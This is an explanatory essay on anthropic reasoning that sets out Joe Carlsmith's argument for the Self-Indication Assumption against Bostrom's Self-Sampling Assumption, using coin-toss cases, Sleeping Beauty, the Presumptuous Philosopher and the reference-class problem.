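# Carlsmith's argument that your existence is evidence: the Self-Indication Assumption against the Self-Sampling Assumption

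## Two rules for learning from your own existence

Anthropic reasoning is the branch of epistemology that studies what you can learn from the fact that you exist and from the situation you find yourself in. Two of its best-known rules conflict. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more people have your evidence. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) favours hypotheses on which people with your evidence make up a larger share of some wider group. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published four blog posts arguing that SIA is the better rule, and a year later he reworked them into a chapter of his Oxford doctoral thesis.

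Carlsmith opens with a case called God's extreme coin toss. You wake up alone in a white room and read on the wall that God tossed a fair coin. On heads, God created one person in a room like yours. On tails, God created a million people, each in such a room. You may take all of this as true. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

SIA puts the probability of heads at about one in a million, because the tails outcome contains a million times as many people who might be you. SSA puts it at one half. Everyone God created is in your position on either outcome, so the share is 100 per cent both ways and the probability stays at the fair coin's one half. Carlsmith chose the case partly because it is among the worst for SIA. In cosmology, SIA's reasoning would make an armchair philosopher nearly certain of one theory of the universe simply because that theory implies more people.

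### Where the argument comes from

Carlsmith invented neither rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed SSA in his London School of Economics dissertation, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000). Carlsmith's case probably gets its name from a section of the dissertation titled "God's Coin Toss". Bostrom then developed SSA at length in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), which Carlsmith argues with throughout.

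The first of Carlsmith's posts sets out both rules and argues that SIA does not need SSA as a basis. The second contains most of the case against SSA, including its odd predictions about coins not yet tossed. In a short third post, Carlsmith sets betting arguments aside because how you should bet depends on your decision theory and how much you care about your copies, as well as on what you believe. The last, *SIA > SSA, part 4* (2021), defends SIA against its best-known objections and discusses whether a third theory might be better than both.

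The thesis, *A Stranger Priority* (2022), keeps the posts' argument and most of their cases. Its first chapter makes the argument more precise by adding exact definitions, formulas for any number of hypotheses, and an account of what you are supposed to know before you apply either rule.

Carlsmith also credits much to conversations with the researcher Katja Grace and to her earlier work. Her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), applied SIA, SSA and a third principle to the risk of human extinction. Her blog post announcing the thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, had already given the two rules in the form Carlsmith uses: SIA makes a world's probability proportional to the number of people in it whom you could be, and SSA makes it proportional to the fraction of people in it whom you could be.

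### What the rules count

An *objective world* is a complete hypothesis about what exists, leaving out who or where you are. A *centered world* is an objective world together with a person and a time in it that might be you, now. "The coin landed tails" is a claim about the objective world, while "The coin landed tails and I am the person in room 1" specifies a centered world. The extreme coin toss therefore has two objective worlds and 1,000,001 centered ones.

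Your *epistemic situation* is all the evidence you have at a given time, including apparent memories. Two people can be in the same epistemic situation, and so can one person at two different times. In Carlsmith's example, a brain in a vat has the same tea-drinking experience twice, with its memory wiped in between. To cover such cases, both rules count *observer-moments*, each of which is an observer at one time. Carlsmith doesn't say how to divide a life into moments. He needs only the ratios, so ten minutes of observing must contain ten times as many moments as one minute. In the white rooms, everyone is awake for the same length of time, so counting people gives the same result.

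The *prior* is the probability of each objective world before you apply SIA or SSA. For a fair coin it is 1/2. For a theory of cosmology or a forecast of human extinction, it comes from the ordinary evidence available. In the thesis's more exact definition, the prior already includes the fact that *someone* is in your epistemic situation, but not the fact that *you* are. SIA and SSA differ in how they add that second fact.

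Under SSA, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from a group called the *reference class*, which can include people you know you are not. Bostrom's first statement of SSA doesn't specify who belongs to this group, and much of the later dispute comes from that omission. In the coin tosses here, the reference class is everyone God creates, but not God.

### The two formulas

For any objective world w, let n(w) be the number of observer-moments in your epistemic situation, and r(w) the number in your reference class. SIA multiplies the prior of each world by n. SSA multiplies it by n/r. The results no longer add up to one, so you divide each by the total over all the worlds v still in play:

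SIA: P(w) = prior(w) · n(w) / Σ prior(v) · n(v)

SSA: P(w) = prior(w) · (n(w)/r(w)) / Σ prior(v) · (n(v)/r(v))

(Anyone who goes back to Carlsmith's text will find the SSA fraction described in words as the fraction of people in your epistemic situation who are in the reference class. That is the wrong way round. The formula and all the worked cases use n/r, the fraction of the reference class who are in your epistemic situation.)

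The last step in both rules is to divide each world's probability equally among the people in it whom you might be. Carlsmith adapts this principle from the philosopher Adam Elga and supports it with an example. If God has made ten exact copies of you in ten rooms, and you cannot see the room numbers, you should give each room a probability of 10 per cent. It would be bizarre to give room 1 13 per cent and room 2 52 per cent. The principle has critics, but SIA and SSA rely on it equally.

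In the extreme coin toss, SIA assigns each of the 1,000,001 candidates the same probability, one in 1,000,001. SSA assigns 1/2 to the lone person in the heads world and one in two million to each of the million people in the tails world.

Real people never share exactly the same evidence, since the wrinkles on their hands or the shade of white on the wall will differ, so it is unclear whether a million people in white rooms really means n = 1,000,000. Carlsmith answers with a smaller case. God creates one person on heads and two on tails, then tosses another coin for each person to decide whether that person has evidence A or evidence B. You have A. Four worlds contain at least one person with A: heads with A, tails with A in both rooms, tails with A in only the first room, and tails with A in only the second. Their priors are in the ratio 2:1:1:1. Under SIA, the ratio becomes 2:2:1:1, so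 the probability of heads is 1/3. Under SSA, it becomes 2:1:½:½, so the probability of heads is 1/2. You get the same answers if you ignore the extra coins and treat the two tails people as identical. Treating people as having the same evidence is therefore harmless, provided your particular evidence is equally likely to turn up in any of the rooms.

### Why the prior has to move at all

Carlsmith uses a second case, God's coin toss with equal numbers, to answer anyone who would reject both formulas and stay at 1/2 whatever happens because the coin was fair. He treats this case as the starting point for the whole subject. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in white rooms either way. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue. On tails, all ten get red. You wake up and see that your jacket is red.

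Here both rules give heads a probability of 1/11. Under SIA, the odds shift ten to one towards tails because one person has your evidence if the coin lands heads and ten do if it lands tails. Under SSA, they shift by the same ratio because people with your evidence make up a tenth of the reference class if the coin lands heads and all of it if it lands tails. The table compares the two coin tosses. The probability of heads is the heads figure divided by the sum of the heads and tails figures.

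| Case and outcome | n | r | SIA: prior × n | SSA: prior × n/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme toss, heads | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Extreme toss, tails | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1/2 |
| Equal numbers, heads | 1 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Equal numbers, tails | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1/2 |

A person who stays at 1/2 skips straight to the sharing-out step, giving 50 per cent to being the one red-jacketed person in the heads world and 5 per cent to being each of the ten in the tails world. The problem is that this person has learned nothing about the coin from the jacket.

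Seeing the red jacket should have changed your probability for heads. Before you looked, you might have been any of twenty people, ten on heads and ten on tails, each with probability 1/20. Seeing red rules out nine of them, all in the heads world. The remaining eleven are equally probable and only one is in the heads world, so the probability of heads is now 1/11. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. A red jacket was certain on tails and had a one-in-ten chance on heads, so finding one is evidence for tails. Carlsmith notes that Halpern and Meacham accept staying at 1/2 both before and after the look, as does Neal when the red-jacketed people are exact copies of each other. He counts this against their views. That seems right, because it is hard to think of a reason for ignoring the jacket that would not also justify ignoring a lot of other evidence.

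The agreement between SIA and SSA depends on the nine people in blue, though. Suppose that on heads God had made only the one person in red. SIA still gives heads 1/11, since n is unchanged. SSA now gives heads 1/2, because the person in red is the entire reference class on heads. Removing people who are certainly not you therefore changes SSA's answer but not SIA's.

SSA also gets the jackets right only if its reference class is wide enough. With the *minimal reference class*, which includes only those in your epistemic situation, r equals n in every world, so n/r is always 1 and heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom therefore has to decide how wide the class should be, which a follower of SIA doesn't need to do.

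### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* states the two rules in different words. There, SSA is the rule that one should "reason as if one were a random sample" of the observers in one's reference class. Bostrom calls this version preliminary and, by the end of the book, replaces it with a Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, which samples observer-moments instead of observers. Carlsmith uses the name "SSA" for the strong version.

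Bostrom states SIA as the rule that, given that you exist, you should, other things equal, "favor hypotheses according to which many ..." over those with few. His rule covers observers in general, while Carlsmith's counts only those who have your evidence. Carlsmith also treats SIA as a rival to SSA, whereas Bostrom treats it as something to add to SSA.

Bostrom's example has a machine, the incubator, in place of God. If the coin lands tails, the machine makes one man, with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine makes two, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. With SSA alone, the probability of tails is 1/2 before the lights come on and 2/3 afterward. With SIA added, it is 1/3 before and 1/2 afterward.

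Carlsmith's version of SIA gives the same pair of answers as that combination. Bostrom's SIA multiplies each prior by r, the size of the reference class, and SSA then multiplies by n/r. The r cancels, leaving n, so the choice of reference class doesn't affect the result. Carlsmith prefers to multiply by n from the start rather than raise a world's probability and then remove most of the increase. He thinks the two-step method has given SIA a misleading reputation for favoring crowded worlds. If you can see that your jacket is red, SIA doesn't make a hypothesis more likely for adding a million people who can see that theirs are blue.

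Under SSA, you can learn something from the fact that you exist, although people often summarise it as the view that you can't. Suppose God rolled a fair three-sided die and created nobody, one person or a million people, depending on the result, and you wake up in a white room. Both SSA and SIA rule out the first outcome, since it contains no one in your epistemic situation. (The thesis builds this step into the prior, which avoids dividing zero by zero when calculating n/r for an empty world.) Under SSA, the other two outcomes therefore go from 1/3 each to 1/2 each. SSA doesn't favour the million over the one, because once a world has anybody in your position, it gives no extra weight to having more such people unless they also become a larger share of the reference class.

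## Carlsmith's case that existing is evidence

SIA favours a world of a million people over a world of one, and Carlsmith explains why by imagining a hat that holds everyone who might have had exactly your evidence. To fill a world, God draws as many people at random as that world needs, and you may not be among them. If the hat holds N people and God draws one, your chance of being drawn is 1/N. If God draws a million, your chance is a million times greater. Your existence is therefore evidence for the larger world, much as winning a lottery is evidence that it gave out many prizes.

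The picture depends on the claim that you might not have existed even in a world where somebody has your evidence. Under SSA, this is false, because you exist in any world that contains someone in your position.

Carlsmith is not fond of the image of God drawing people from a hat that holds all possible people. If the number of possible people is finite, it cancels out of the comparison. But there may well be infinitely many, and then your chance of being drawn is zero whether God draws one person or a million, so there is no ratio to update on. He also finds the metaphysics suspicious. So did a reader of the forum post *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists*, who objected that the update works only if humans really came from a finite stock of immaterial souls, and that there is no evidence they did.

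In Carlsmith's other story, you treat yourself as a random pick from all the people who might exist with your evidence, each weighted by their probability of existing. Suppose God creates one person on heads and two on tails. Each of the three candidates has a prior probability of 1/2 of existing, so you give each of them 1/3, and heads gets 1/3, which is SIA's answer. But tails now has a probability of 2/3, which makes each tails candidate twice as likely to exist as the heads candidate. If you reweight accordingly, heads falls to 1/5. Further rounds take it to 1/9, then 1/17, and so on toward certainty of tails. Carlsmith sees nothing in the story to justify stopping after one round. One reason to stop seems to be that the second round uses your existence as evidence again, and nobody should count the same evidence twice. Carlsmith uses the stories only to pump intuitions, and rests SIA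 on its formula and its answers in particular cases.

### Why only people with your evidence count

The hat contains only people with your evidence because nobody else is a candidate for being you. In *Learning from the fact that you exist*, the first of the four posts, Carlsmith adds that if all you knew about yourself was that you were an observer, every observer would be a candidate and SIA would favour worlds simply for having more observers, but you know much more about yourself than that.

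Bostrom's two-step version of SIA, in which the reference class cancels out, gives the same answers. The first step is to multiply by r, which Carlsmith calls R-SIA (short for "reference-class SIA").

Suppose God tosses a fair coin. On heads, God creates one person in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle. On tails, God creates ten people in white rooms. You are a person in a white room, so n is 1 on heads and 10 on tails. The table leaves out the prior, which is the same for both outcomes.

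| Reference class | SSA alone, heads : tails | Probability of heads | R-SIA, then SSA, heads : tails | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 1 × 1 : 10 × 1 | 1/11 |
| People and chimpanzees | 1/10 : 1 | 1/11 | 10 × 1/10 : 10 × 1 | 1/11 |

With SSA alone, your view of the coin depends on whether your reference class includes chimpanzees, but adding R-SIA removes that dependence. Carlsmith thinks that presenting SIA as an addition to SSA undersells it, because if every reference class gives the same answer, you may as well do without one. The two versions of SIA always agree, so his dislike of what he calls the "inflate-and-claw-back" method is about explanation. The difference still matters to the debate, because a critic who first sees SIA as a correction to SSA will reasonably ask why the correction should exactly cancel the effect of the reference class.

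### Could you have observed anything else?

Carlsmith's second post uses a case about survival to answer a common objection, that existing can't be evidence for anything because you could never have observed the opposite. If God had left you in the hat, you wouldn't be around to notice. Carlsmith suspects that this thought is behind Bostrom's view. In his case, you are one of a hundred people in white rooms. God will kill ninety-nine of you if a coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, and will then ring a bell. You hear the bell. You couldn't have heard it if God had killed you, but you had a 99 per cent chance of hearing it on tails and a 1 per cent chance on heads, so you should now be 99 per cent confident of tails.

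Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, makes a similar point about creation. You have to exist before you can ask a question or weigh evidence, but it doesn't follow that your existence was settled before anything else. Hansen objects to models of these puzzles that assume this order by filling an urn and then drawing a ball that stands for you, which guarantees that you are in the urn. Hansen would pick your ball first and then fill the urn, so your ball might not go in.

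A defender of SSA has another argument that is harder to answer than the appeal to observation. The defender can say that I exist, so I exist in whichever of these worlds is real. If the coin in fact landed heads, then I am the one person God created. On this argument, it makes sense to take my existence for granted when I weigh heads against tails.

Carlsmith replies by applying this reasoning to two people at once. Suppose the coin in God's extreme coin toss landed tails, and Bob and Alice are two of the million people created. Bob assumes that he would have existed if the coin had landed heads, and Alice assumes the same about herself. But God would have created only one person on heads, so they can't both be right. We can even suppose that God would have created neither of them, but a third person, Cheryl.

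A defender of SSA can answer that this treats two questions as one. "If the coin had landed heads, would I have existed?" asks what might have happened, and Bob should say no. But he should obviously say yes to "If the coin did land heads, do I exist?", because that question is about what is actually the case. Carlsmith admits that his argument isn't tight and that he has no strong opinion about which reading of "if" is the right one to use. The example of Bob and Alice makes SSA's assumption look odd but doesn't refute it.

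Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, strengthens the distinction with an example. Suzy is about to toss a fair coin, and she names whichever side will come up "Topper". That side has only a 1/2 chance of coming up, yet Suzy can be certain before the toss that Topper will come up, because that is how she defined the name. So something can be a matter of chance and still be certain a priori, that is, without any evidence. Your existence may be like this, since God might easily not have created you, yet you need no evidence to know that you exist. If so, Thomas argues, your existence has no evidential weight for you, and the hat story only seems to work because we confuse what could have happened with what could, for all we know, be true.

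This reply doesn't affect the survival case, where you existed before the bell rang and could wonder whether you would live. Nobody could have wondered beforehand whether God would create them. Carlsmith's strongest supporting argument tries to show that this difference doesn't matter.

### Killing and never creating

Carlsmith adapts a pair of cases from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. In the first, God tosses a fair coin and, whichever way it lands, creates ten people in darkness, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. After an hour, God kills the nine in blue if the coin landed heads, or the one in red if it landed tails, and then rings a bell. You are one of the ten, and you hear the bell. In the second case, God tosses the coin but kills nobody. God creates one person in a red jacket if the coin lands heads, or nine people in blue jackets if it lands tails, again in darkness, and you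 wake up as one of the people created. In each case, how probable is it that your jacket is red, and therefore that the coin landed heads?

SIA gives 10 per cent both times, because one person has your evidence on heads and nine have it on tails.

In the first case, SSA gives a 10 per cent probability that you are wearing red, because when you wake up you are one of ten people however the coin landed. Red and blue jackets carry the same 50 per cent risk of death, so surviving is no evidence of which you have on. In the second case SSA gives 50 per cent, because everybody in either world has your evidence.

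By the time you answer, both cases have either one living person in red or nine in blue, sitting in the dark. The difference is that in the first case some other people used to be alive. Carlsmith doesn't see why that should change your view of how the coin landed. It is also hard to say how long the others would have to live for it to matter, since God could cut the hour to a minute or a second, or kill them just before they first woke up.

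A defender of SSA can reply that the hour matters because of what you believed during it. In the first case you already thought there was a 10 per cent chance that your jacket was red, and the bell gave you no reason to revise that, whereas in the second case you had no earlier belief to preserve. This position is consistent, and anyone who agrees with Thomas that existence is a priori has a motive for holding it.

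The 10 per cent that Carlsmith attributes to SSA comes from counting people, whereas his own definition of SSA counts observer-moments. Suppose the survivors live for D hours after the bell. The reference class then contains 10 + D person-hours on heads and 10 + 9D on tails. Just after the bell, SSA gives heads about 10 per cent if D is one minute, 16 per cent if it is one hour, 36 per cent if it is ten hours, and very nearly 50 per cent if the survivors live out normal lives. Counting moments therefore avoids a sharp line between killing people and never creating them, but it is hardly an improvement, because it makes your credence about a coin that has already landed depend on how long the survivors will go on living.

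### Sleeping Beauty

The same dispute can arise within a single life, as in a problem that philosophers know mainly from Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes up, what probability should she give to heads?

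SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3, because there is one waking like this on heads and two on tails. SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class is her wakings in the experiment. People who answer 1/3 are called thirders, and people who answer 1/2 are called halfers. Halfers argue that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new when she does. Carlsmith replies that she should think of herself as a particular observer-moment, one that might never have occurred and was more likely to occur on tails. On Wednesday, when the experiment is over, she should go back to 1/2, because there is one Wednesday moment on either outcome.

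Pust (2013), in *Sleeping beauty, evidential support and indexical knowledge*, defends a principle that would block this reply. Pust takes an epistemic probability to be a degree of belief that somebody could rationally have in some possible situation. Nobody could rationally doubt that they are awake now, so the probability that Beauty is awake now is always 1, and she can't update on it. The philosopher Terence Horgan, whose argument for 1/3 Pust was criticizing, answered that the probabilities in it were not meant as possible degrees of belief.

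The philosopher Cian Dorr has an argument that avoids this dispute, and Carlsmith uses it as a parallel to the killing case. The researchers wake Beauty on both days whichever way the coin lands, but if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, she hears a bell after about an hour. When she first wakes up, she should give 1/4 to each of the four combinations of heads or tails and Monday or Tuesday. If an hour passes without a bell, she rules out heads and Tuesday. The other three remain equally likely, so her probability for heads falls to 1/3. SSA agrees, and it still agrees if you count observer-moments, because Beauty is awake for the same total time on heads as on tails. But if the researchers let her sleep through Tuesday on heads, as in the original problem, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. Carlsmith thinks it shouldn't matter whether she sleeps through that day or wakes up and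 hears a bell.

The halfer can say that the difference between Dorr's version and the original does matter, because in Dorr's version Beauty might have heard a bell, so the silence gives her new information. In the original, she could not have experienced anything else. But the halfer must also explain what happens when Beauty learns that it is Monday. She starts with 1/2 on heads and 1/4 on each of the two tails wakings, so ruling out Tuesday raises heads to 2/3, even though the coin is fair and she now knows what day it is. To stay at 1/2, she would have to give up ordinary Bayesian updating at that point. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) rejects both the 1/2 view and the 1/3 view in favour of a hybrid. He concedes that the hybrid appears to violate Bayesian updating, but argues that it doesn't.

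Thomas reaches 1/3 without treating existence as evidence. The main premise is that you should match your beliefs to the known chances whenever your evidence picks out a single person and time in each world you can't rule out. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, her evidence would pick out one moment in each world, so she should then consider heads and tails equally likely. Heads-Monday and tails-Monday must therefore already be equally likely when she wakes up. If she learned instead that it was either heads and Monday or tails and Tuesday, her evidence would again pick out one moment in each world, so those two must be equally likely as well. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and heads has probability 1/3.

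Carlsmith doesn't regard principles like Thomas's as competitors to SIA. In the thesis he treats SIA as a way of calculating, without taking a position on whether your existence is a priori. This retreat is sensible, but it means SIA can give the right probabilities even if existing isn't evidence in the sense the hat analogy suggests. Thomas's derivation also relies on knowing the chances, which is easier for coins than for theories of cosmology.

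The 1/3 answer also has unwelcome implications. In *Immortal Beauty*, Jäger (2021) constructs a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which a thirder should be confident of being reincarnated. Carlsmith responds that talk of reincarnation tends to mislead once you are counting observer-moments, but he doesn't deny that the reasoning behind 1/3 also applies to more extreme cases.

### Why bets do not settle it

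Betting losses don't settle the dispute between halfers and thirders, because how Beauty bets depends on her decision theory as well as her belief about the coin. Suppose each time Beauty wakes up, she can take a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer who takes it every time loses twice on tails, and so loses on average. But Carlsmith points out that a halfer may refuse the bet if she follows evidential decision theory, which tells you to choose the act that would be the best news. If she also cares about her other waking, she will reason that on tails she will make the same choice twice and lose $20. A thirder who reasons this way will want $40 on heads to risk $10 on tails, odds that would normally suggest she believes the probability of heads is 1/5.

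Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, goes further and works out what Beauty should do without giving her any anthropic probabilities. At each waking she can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total gain across wakings, always buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay up to £2/3, like a thirder. If she cares about her average gain, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she should pay at most 50p, like a halfer. A selfish Beauty could do either, depending on which other versions of herself she counts as herself. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems, and has given up the view that killing and non-creation are epistemically alike. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, likewise argues that, for practical purposes, purely self-locating beliefs just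 encode your goals. Carlsmith finds Armstrong's programme interesting but thinks it doesn't answer his question, which is what kind of world he is in. Bets can be a poor guide to what someone believes about that. If your sandwich had been poisoned or not depending on a coin toss, you might well turn down a bet that paid $100 if you were about to die and cost you $100 if you weren't, while still thinking the two equally likely.

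## Bostrom's case for SSA and the dispute over reference classes

Bostrom does not appear to have replied to Carlsmith's posts or thesis. His arguments are more than a decade older and respond to earlier defences of SIA, but they are directly relevant to Carlsmith's case.

### Science in a very large universe

Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, starts from cosmological theories on which the universe is so large that someone, somewhere, makes each possible observation. In such a universe, black holes occasionally emit brains in every possible state, and clouds of gas occasionally condense into them. It is then hard to see how any observation could count against any theory, because someone would make that observation whichever theory was true. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that ordinary mistakes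 are enough to cause this problem. Suppose you measure the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang and find it stronger in some directions than in others. If the universe is big enough, some astronomers will get that result by accident even if the radiation is perfectly uniform, so the fact that someone got it is no evidence about whether the radiation is uniform.

Bostrom's solution is to ask how common your observation is, instead of whether it occurs. Suppose one measurement in a thousand gives the wrong answer. If the radiation is uneven, 999 out of every 1,000 observers who measure it will find it uneven, and if it is uniform, only one will. With those observers as the reference class, n/r is 999 times greater if the radiation is uneven, so your result is strong evidence again.

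SIA also passes this test. If the two theories have equally many observers, observing n favours the uneven theory by the same 999 to one. So the argument refutes the view that the evidence is merely that *someone* made the observation, but it doesn't favour SSA over SIA.

But SSA does this without favouring large populations. In his dissertation, Bostrom imagines asking every intelligent species in the universe, by telepathy, whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They would all say yes whether life arises on most Earth-like planets or on hardly any, so we learn nothing about how easily life arises from their answers, or from our own case. Our existence counts only against theories on which intelligent life would probably not have arisen anywhere. Under SIA, by contrast, our existence is evidence that life is common. Bostrom's view is more natural here, and this is much of SSA's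 appeal.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA concerns two cosmological theories. The universe contains a trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion on the second. The ordinary evidence supports both equally, and physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

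The experiment may not change her mind, either. If it favours the first theory by a thousand to one, she still prefers the second by a billion to one. If further results raise the total evidence for the first theory to a million to one, she prefers the second by a million to one. Neal notes that she could dismiss almost any result, since the chance that the experimenters were incompetent or dishonest is surely greater than one in a trillion.

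Carlsmith has some smaller complaints about the case. Nobody should be certain of SIA, so a reasonable person who leans towards it will be less extreme than the philosopher. Imagining her losing bet after bet is also a little unfair, because she almost certainly won't if SIA is right. And the extra observers matter under SIA only if you might be one of them.

His main reply builds on that last point. Suppose both theories place the Earth at the centre of a finite sphere of space, which is bigger on the second theory, and everyone can tell whether they are at the centre. The number of people with your evidence is now the same on both theories, so under SIA you wait for the experiment. But under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, your share of the class is a trillion times greater on the first theory, so the follower of SSA now tells the physicists not to bother. The Doomsday Argument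 has the same structure.

Carlsmith thinks SSA's extreme verdicts are worse than SIA's, because they extend to events that haven't happened yet. In his example, God has created you, in a red jacket, and is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, God will create nobody else, and if it lands tails, a million people in blue jackets. (Carlsmith swaps heads and tails in his setup, but his verdict requires this order.) Under SSA you should be almost certain of heads, since on tails your chance of being the person in the red jacket would be one in 1,000,001.

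In another version of the case, a boulder rolling towards a puppy replaces the coin, and it has a one-in-a-million chance of swerving. You resolve that if it doesn't swerve, you will press a button that creates a trillion people. Under SSA, the odds are then about a million to one that the boulder will swerve.

Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, defends SSA against a similar case of Bostrom's, in which a world government tries to prevent gamma-ray bursts by resolving to found many more space colonies if they happen. He argues that an earlier event can coherently depend on a later one unless somebody can use the earlier event to prevent the later one, which nobody can do here. He answers the complaint that the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth shouldn't depend on what would follow from it by saying that this kind of probability reflects our ignorance and isn't an objective chance.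 His first argument shows that SSA doesn't lead to a contradiction, but not that anyone should expect the bursts not to happen. His point about ignorance is also less helpful when the event is a fair coin toss.

SIA has its own version of the puppy case. You set up a machine that, if the boulder swerves, will make a trillion copies of you, each in a sealed white room. You then enter one yourself. Before you go in, you expect the puppy to die. Once you are inside, SIA makes you confident, at odds of about a million to one, that it lived. Carlsmith concedes that this is uncomfortable, but thinks it is less bad than SSA's version because you don't expect beforehand that the machine will save the puppy.

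None of this makes the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning look any better, and Carlsmith agrees that the result is very bad. He thinks we should consider accepting it anyway, because it extends the reasoning behind the 1/3 answer in Sleeping Beauty and because SSA is no more modest. The comparison with SSA seems to me to give him less support than he needs, since it removes one reason for preferring SSA but doesn't make odds of a trillion to one any easier to believe.

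### Infinite worlds

SIA's problem gets worse as the hypotheses get stranger. Suppose the universe consists of a civilisation that does nothing but simulate your present experience, over and over. This hypothesis is very improbable, but the number of copies can grow faster than the prior shrinks. Carlsmith compares this to Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises you so much that even a tiny chance of getting it outweighs everything else. Expected utility theory has that problem too, and he doesn't think we should abandon it yet for that reason.

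If there might be infinitely many people with your evidence, SIA gives that possibility a probability of 1. Bostrom (1998) raised this objection to SIA on a mailing list, in a message titled *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*. The economist Robin Hanson replied that it holds only if you give infinite universes some positive prior probability, and that a probability of 1 isn't quite certainty. Both points are fair, but most cosmologists would give both infinite and finite universes a positive prior.

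Carlsmith answers that SSA can make you just as sure of the opposite. If you know enough about your location to narrow yourself down to a finite group, n is finite. In an infinite world r is infinite, so n/r is zero. He grants that this may be slightly better than SIA's position.

Another problem with SIA is that it makes you certain the world is infinite but doesn't determine which infinite world you are in. Suppose God creates an endless line of people. On heads, one in every million has a red jacket and the rest have blue, and on tails all of them have red. Your jacket is red. SIA multiplies both priors by infinity, so it gives no answer. Under SSA, n/r is infinity over infinity, which is also undefined, but a natural repair is to take the share of red jackets within a sphere and let the sphere grow. This gives one in a million on heads and 1 on tails, so tails is a million times more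 likely.

A follower of SIA could likewise use the density of people with your evidence. But either repair makes your probabilities depend on where people are standing. If God moved the people in red closer together, your view of the coin could change even though nobody had been added or removed. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2017), by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr, develops a Bayesian framework that covers infinite populations, but Carlsmith regards the general problem as unsolved.

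### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA's answers depend on the choice of reference class, a problem SIA avoids. In the coin toss with people and chimpanzees, a person who follows SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/11, depending on whether chimpanzees belong to the class. Carlsmith asks what could make either answer the right one. Bostrom doesn't believe that God, or anything else, actually assigns you at random to a member of the class. Without such a process, it is hard to see what rules out an arbitrary class, such as Winston Churchill, five distant aliens and the 47 pigs that acted in the film *Babe*.

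The least arbitrary wide class is probably the class of all observer-moments, and Carlsmith thinks this is the best version of SSA. But it isn't obvious why the class should stop at observers. Knowing that you aren't a rock doesn't justify excluding rocks, because the class is meant to include things you know you aren't, such as chimpanzees. A wide class also favours solipsism, the view that you are the only mind there is. If the class would otherwise contain 100 billion people, SSA favours solipsism by 100 billion to one. Bostrom rejects the class of all observer-moments because he wants to avoid the Doomsday Argument and the predictions about untossed coins.

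Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. Bayesians accept that reasonable people start with different priors, because strong evidence brings them together. Perhaps reasonable people can also choose different reference classes and still agree on what matters, such as whether scientific observations are generally reliable. Carlsmith thinks this helps somewhat, but he considers it a serious drawback that SSA needs a second subjective ingredient that nobody can explain. Neal rejects the comparison. He argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world but a choice of reference class doesn't, so the choice shouldn't affect what you believe about the facts. I find this persuasive, because two people who agree on every fact about chimpanzees can still disagree about the coin if only one of them includes chimpanzees in the reference class.

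### A class that changes with what you know

Bostrom's more ambitious proposal is to let the reference class depend on what you know. Carlsmith tests it on a case with jackets. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates one person in a red jacket. If it lands tails, God creates one person in a red jacket and a million in blue ones. You wake in the dark, then the lights come on and you see that your jacket is red.

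Under SIA, you are almost certain of tails in the dark and return to 1/2 in the light. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, you start at 1/2 in the dark and become almost certain of heads in the light. Bostrom wants your credence in heads to be 1/2 both times, so he limits the reference class to people in the dark while you are in the dark, and to people who know that their jacket is red once you are in the light. Everyone in the class then has your evidence, so n/r is 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

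This looks like a failure to update. Seeing red rules out a million people you might have been, all of them on tails, yet your view of the coin stays the same. Bostrom replies that you have also lost the information that you are someone who doesn't know the colour of your jacket. Carlsmith answers that we lose information of this kind whenever a clock ticks, and nobody thinks this excuses us from ordinary updating.

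His more damaging objection uses a version in which God creates a million people either way. On heads they all have red jackets, and on tails one has red and the rest have blue. When you see that your jacket is red, you should be almost certain of heads, and Bostrom agrees. But if the reference class contains only people who know that their jacket is red, n/r is again 1 on both outcomes, so you stay at 1/2. The table gives the probability of heads on each approach.

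| Case | SIA | SSA, everyone in the class | SSA, class changes with what you know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal numbers, dark | about one in a million | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Unequal numbers, red jacket seen | 1/2 | almost 1 | 1/2 |
| Equal numbers, dark | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equal numbers, red jacket seen | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1/2 |

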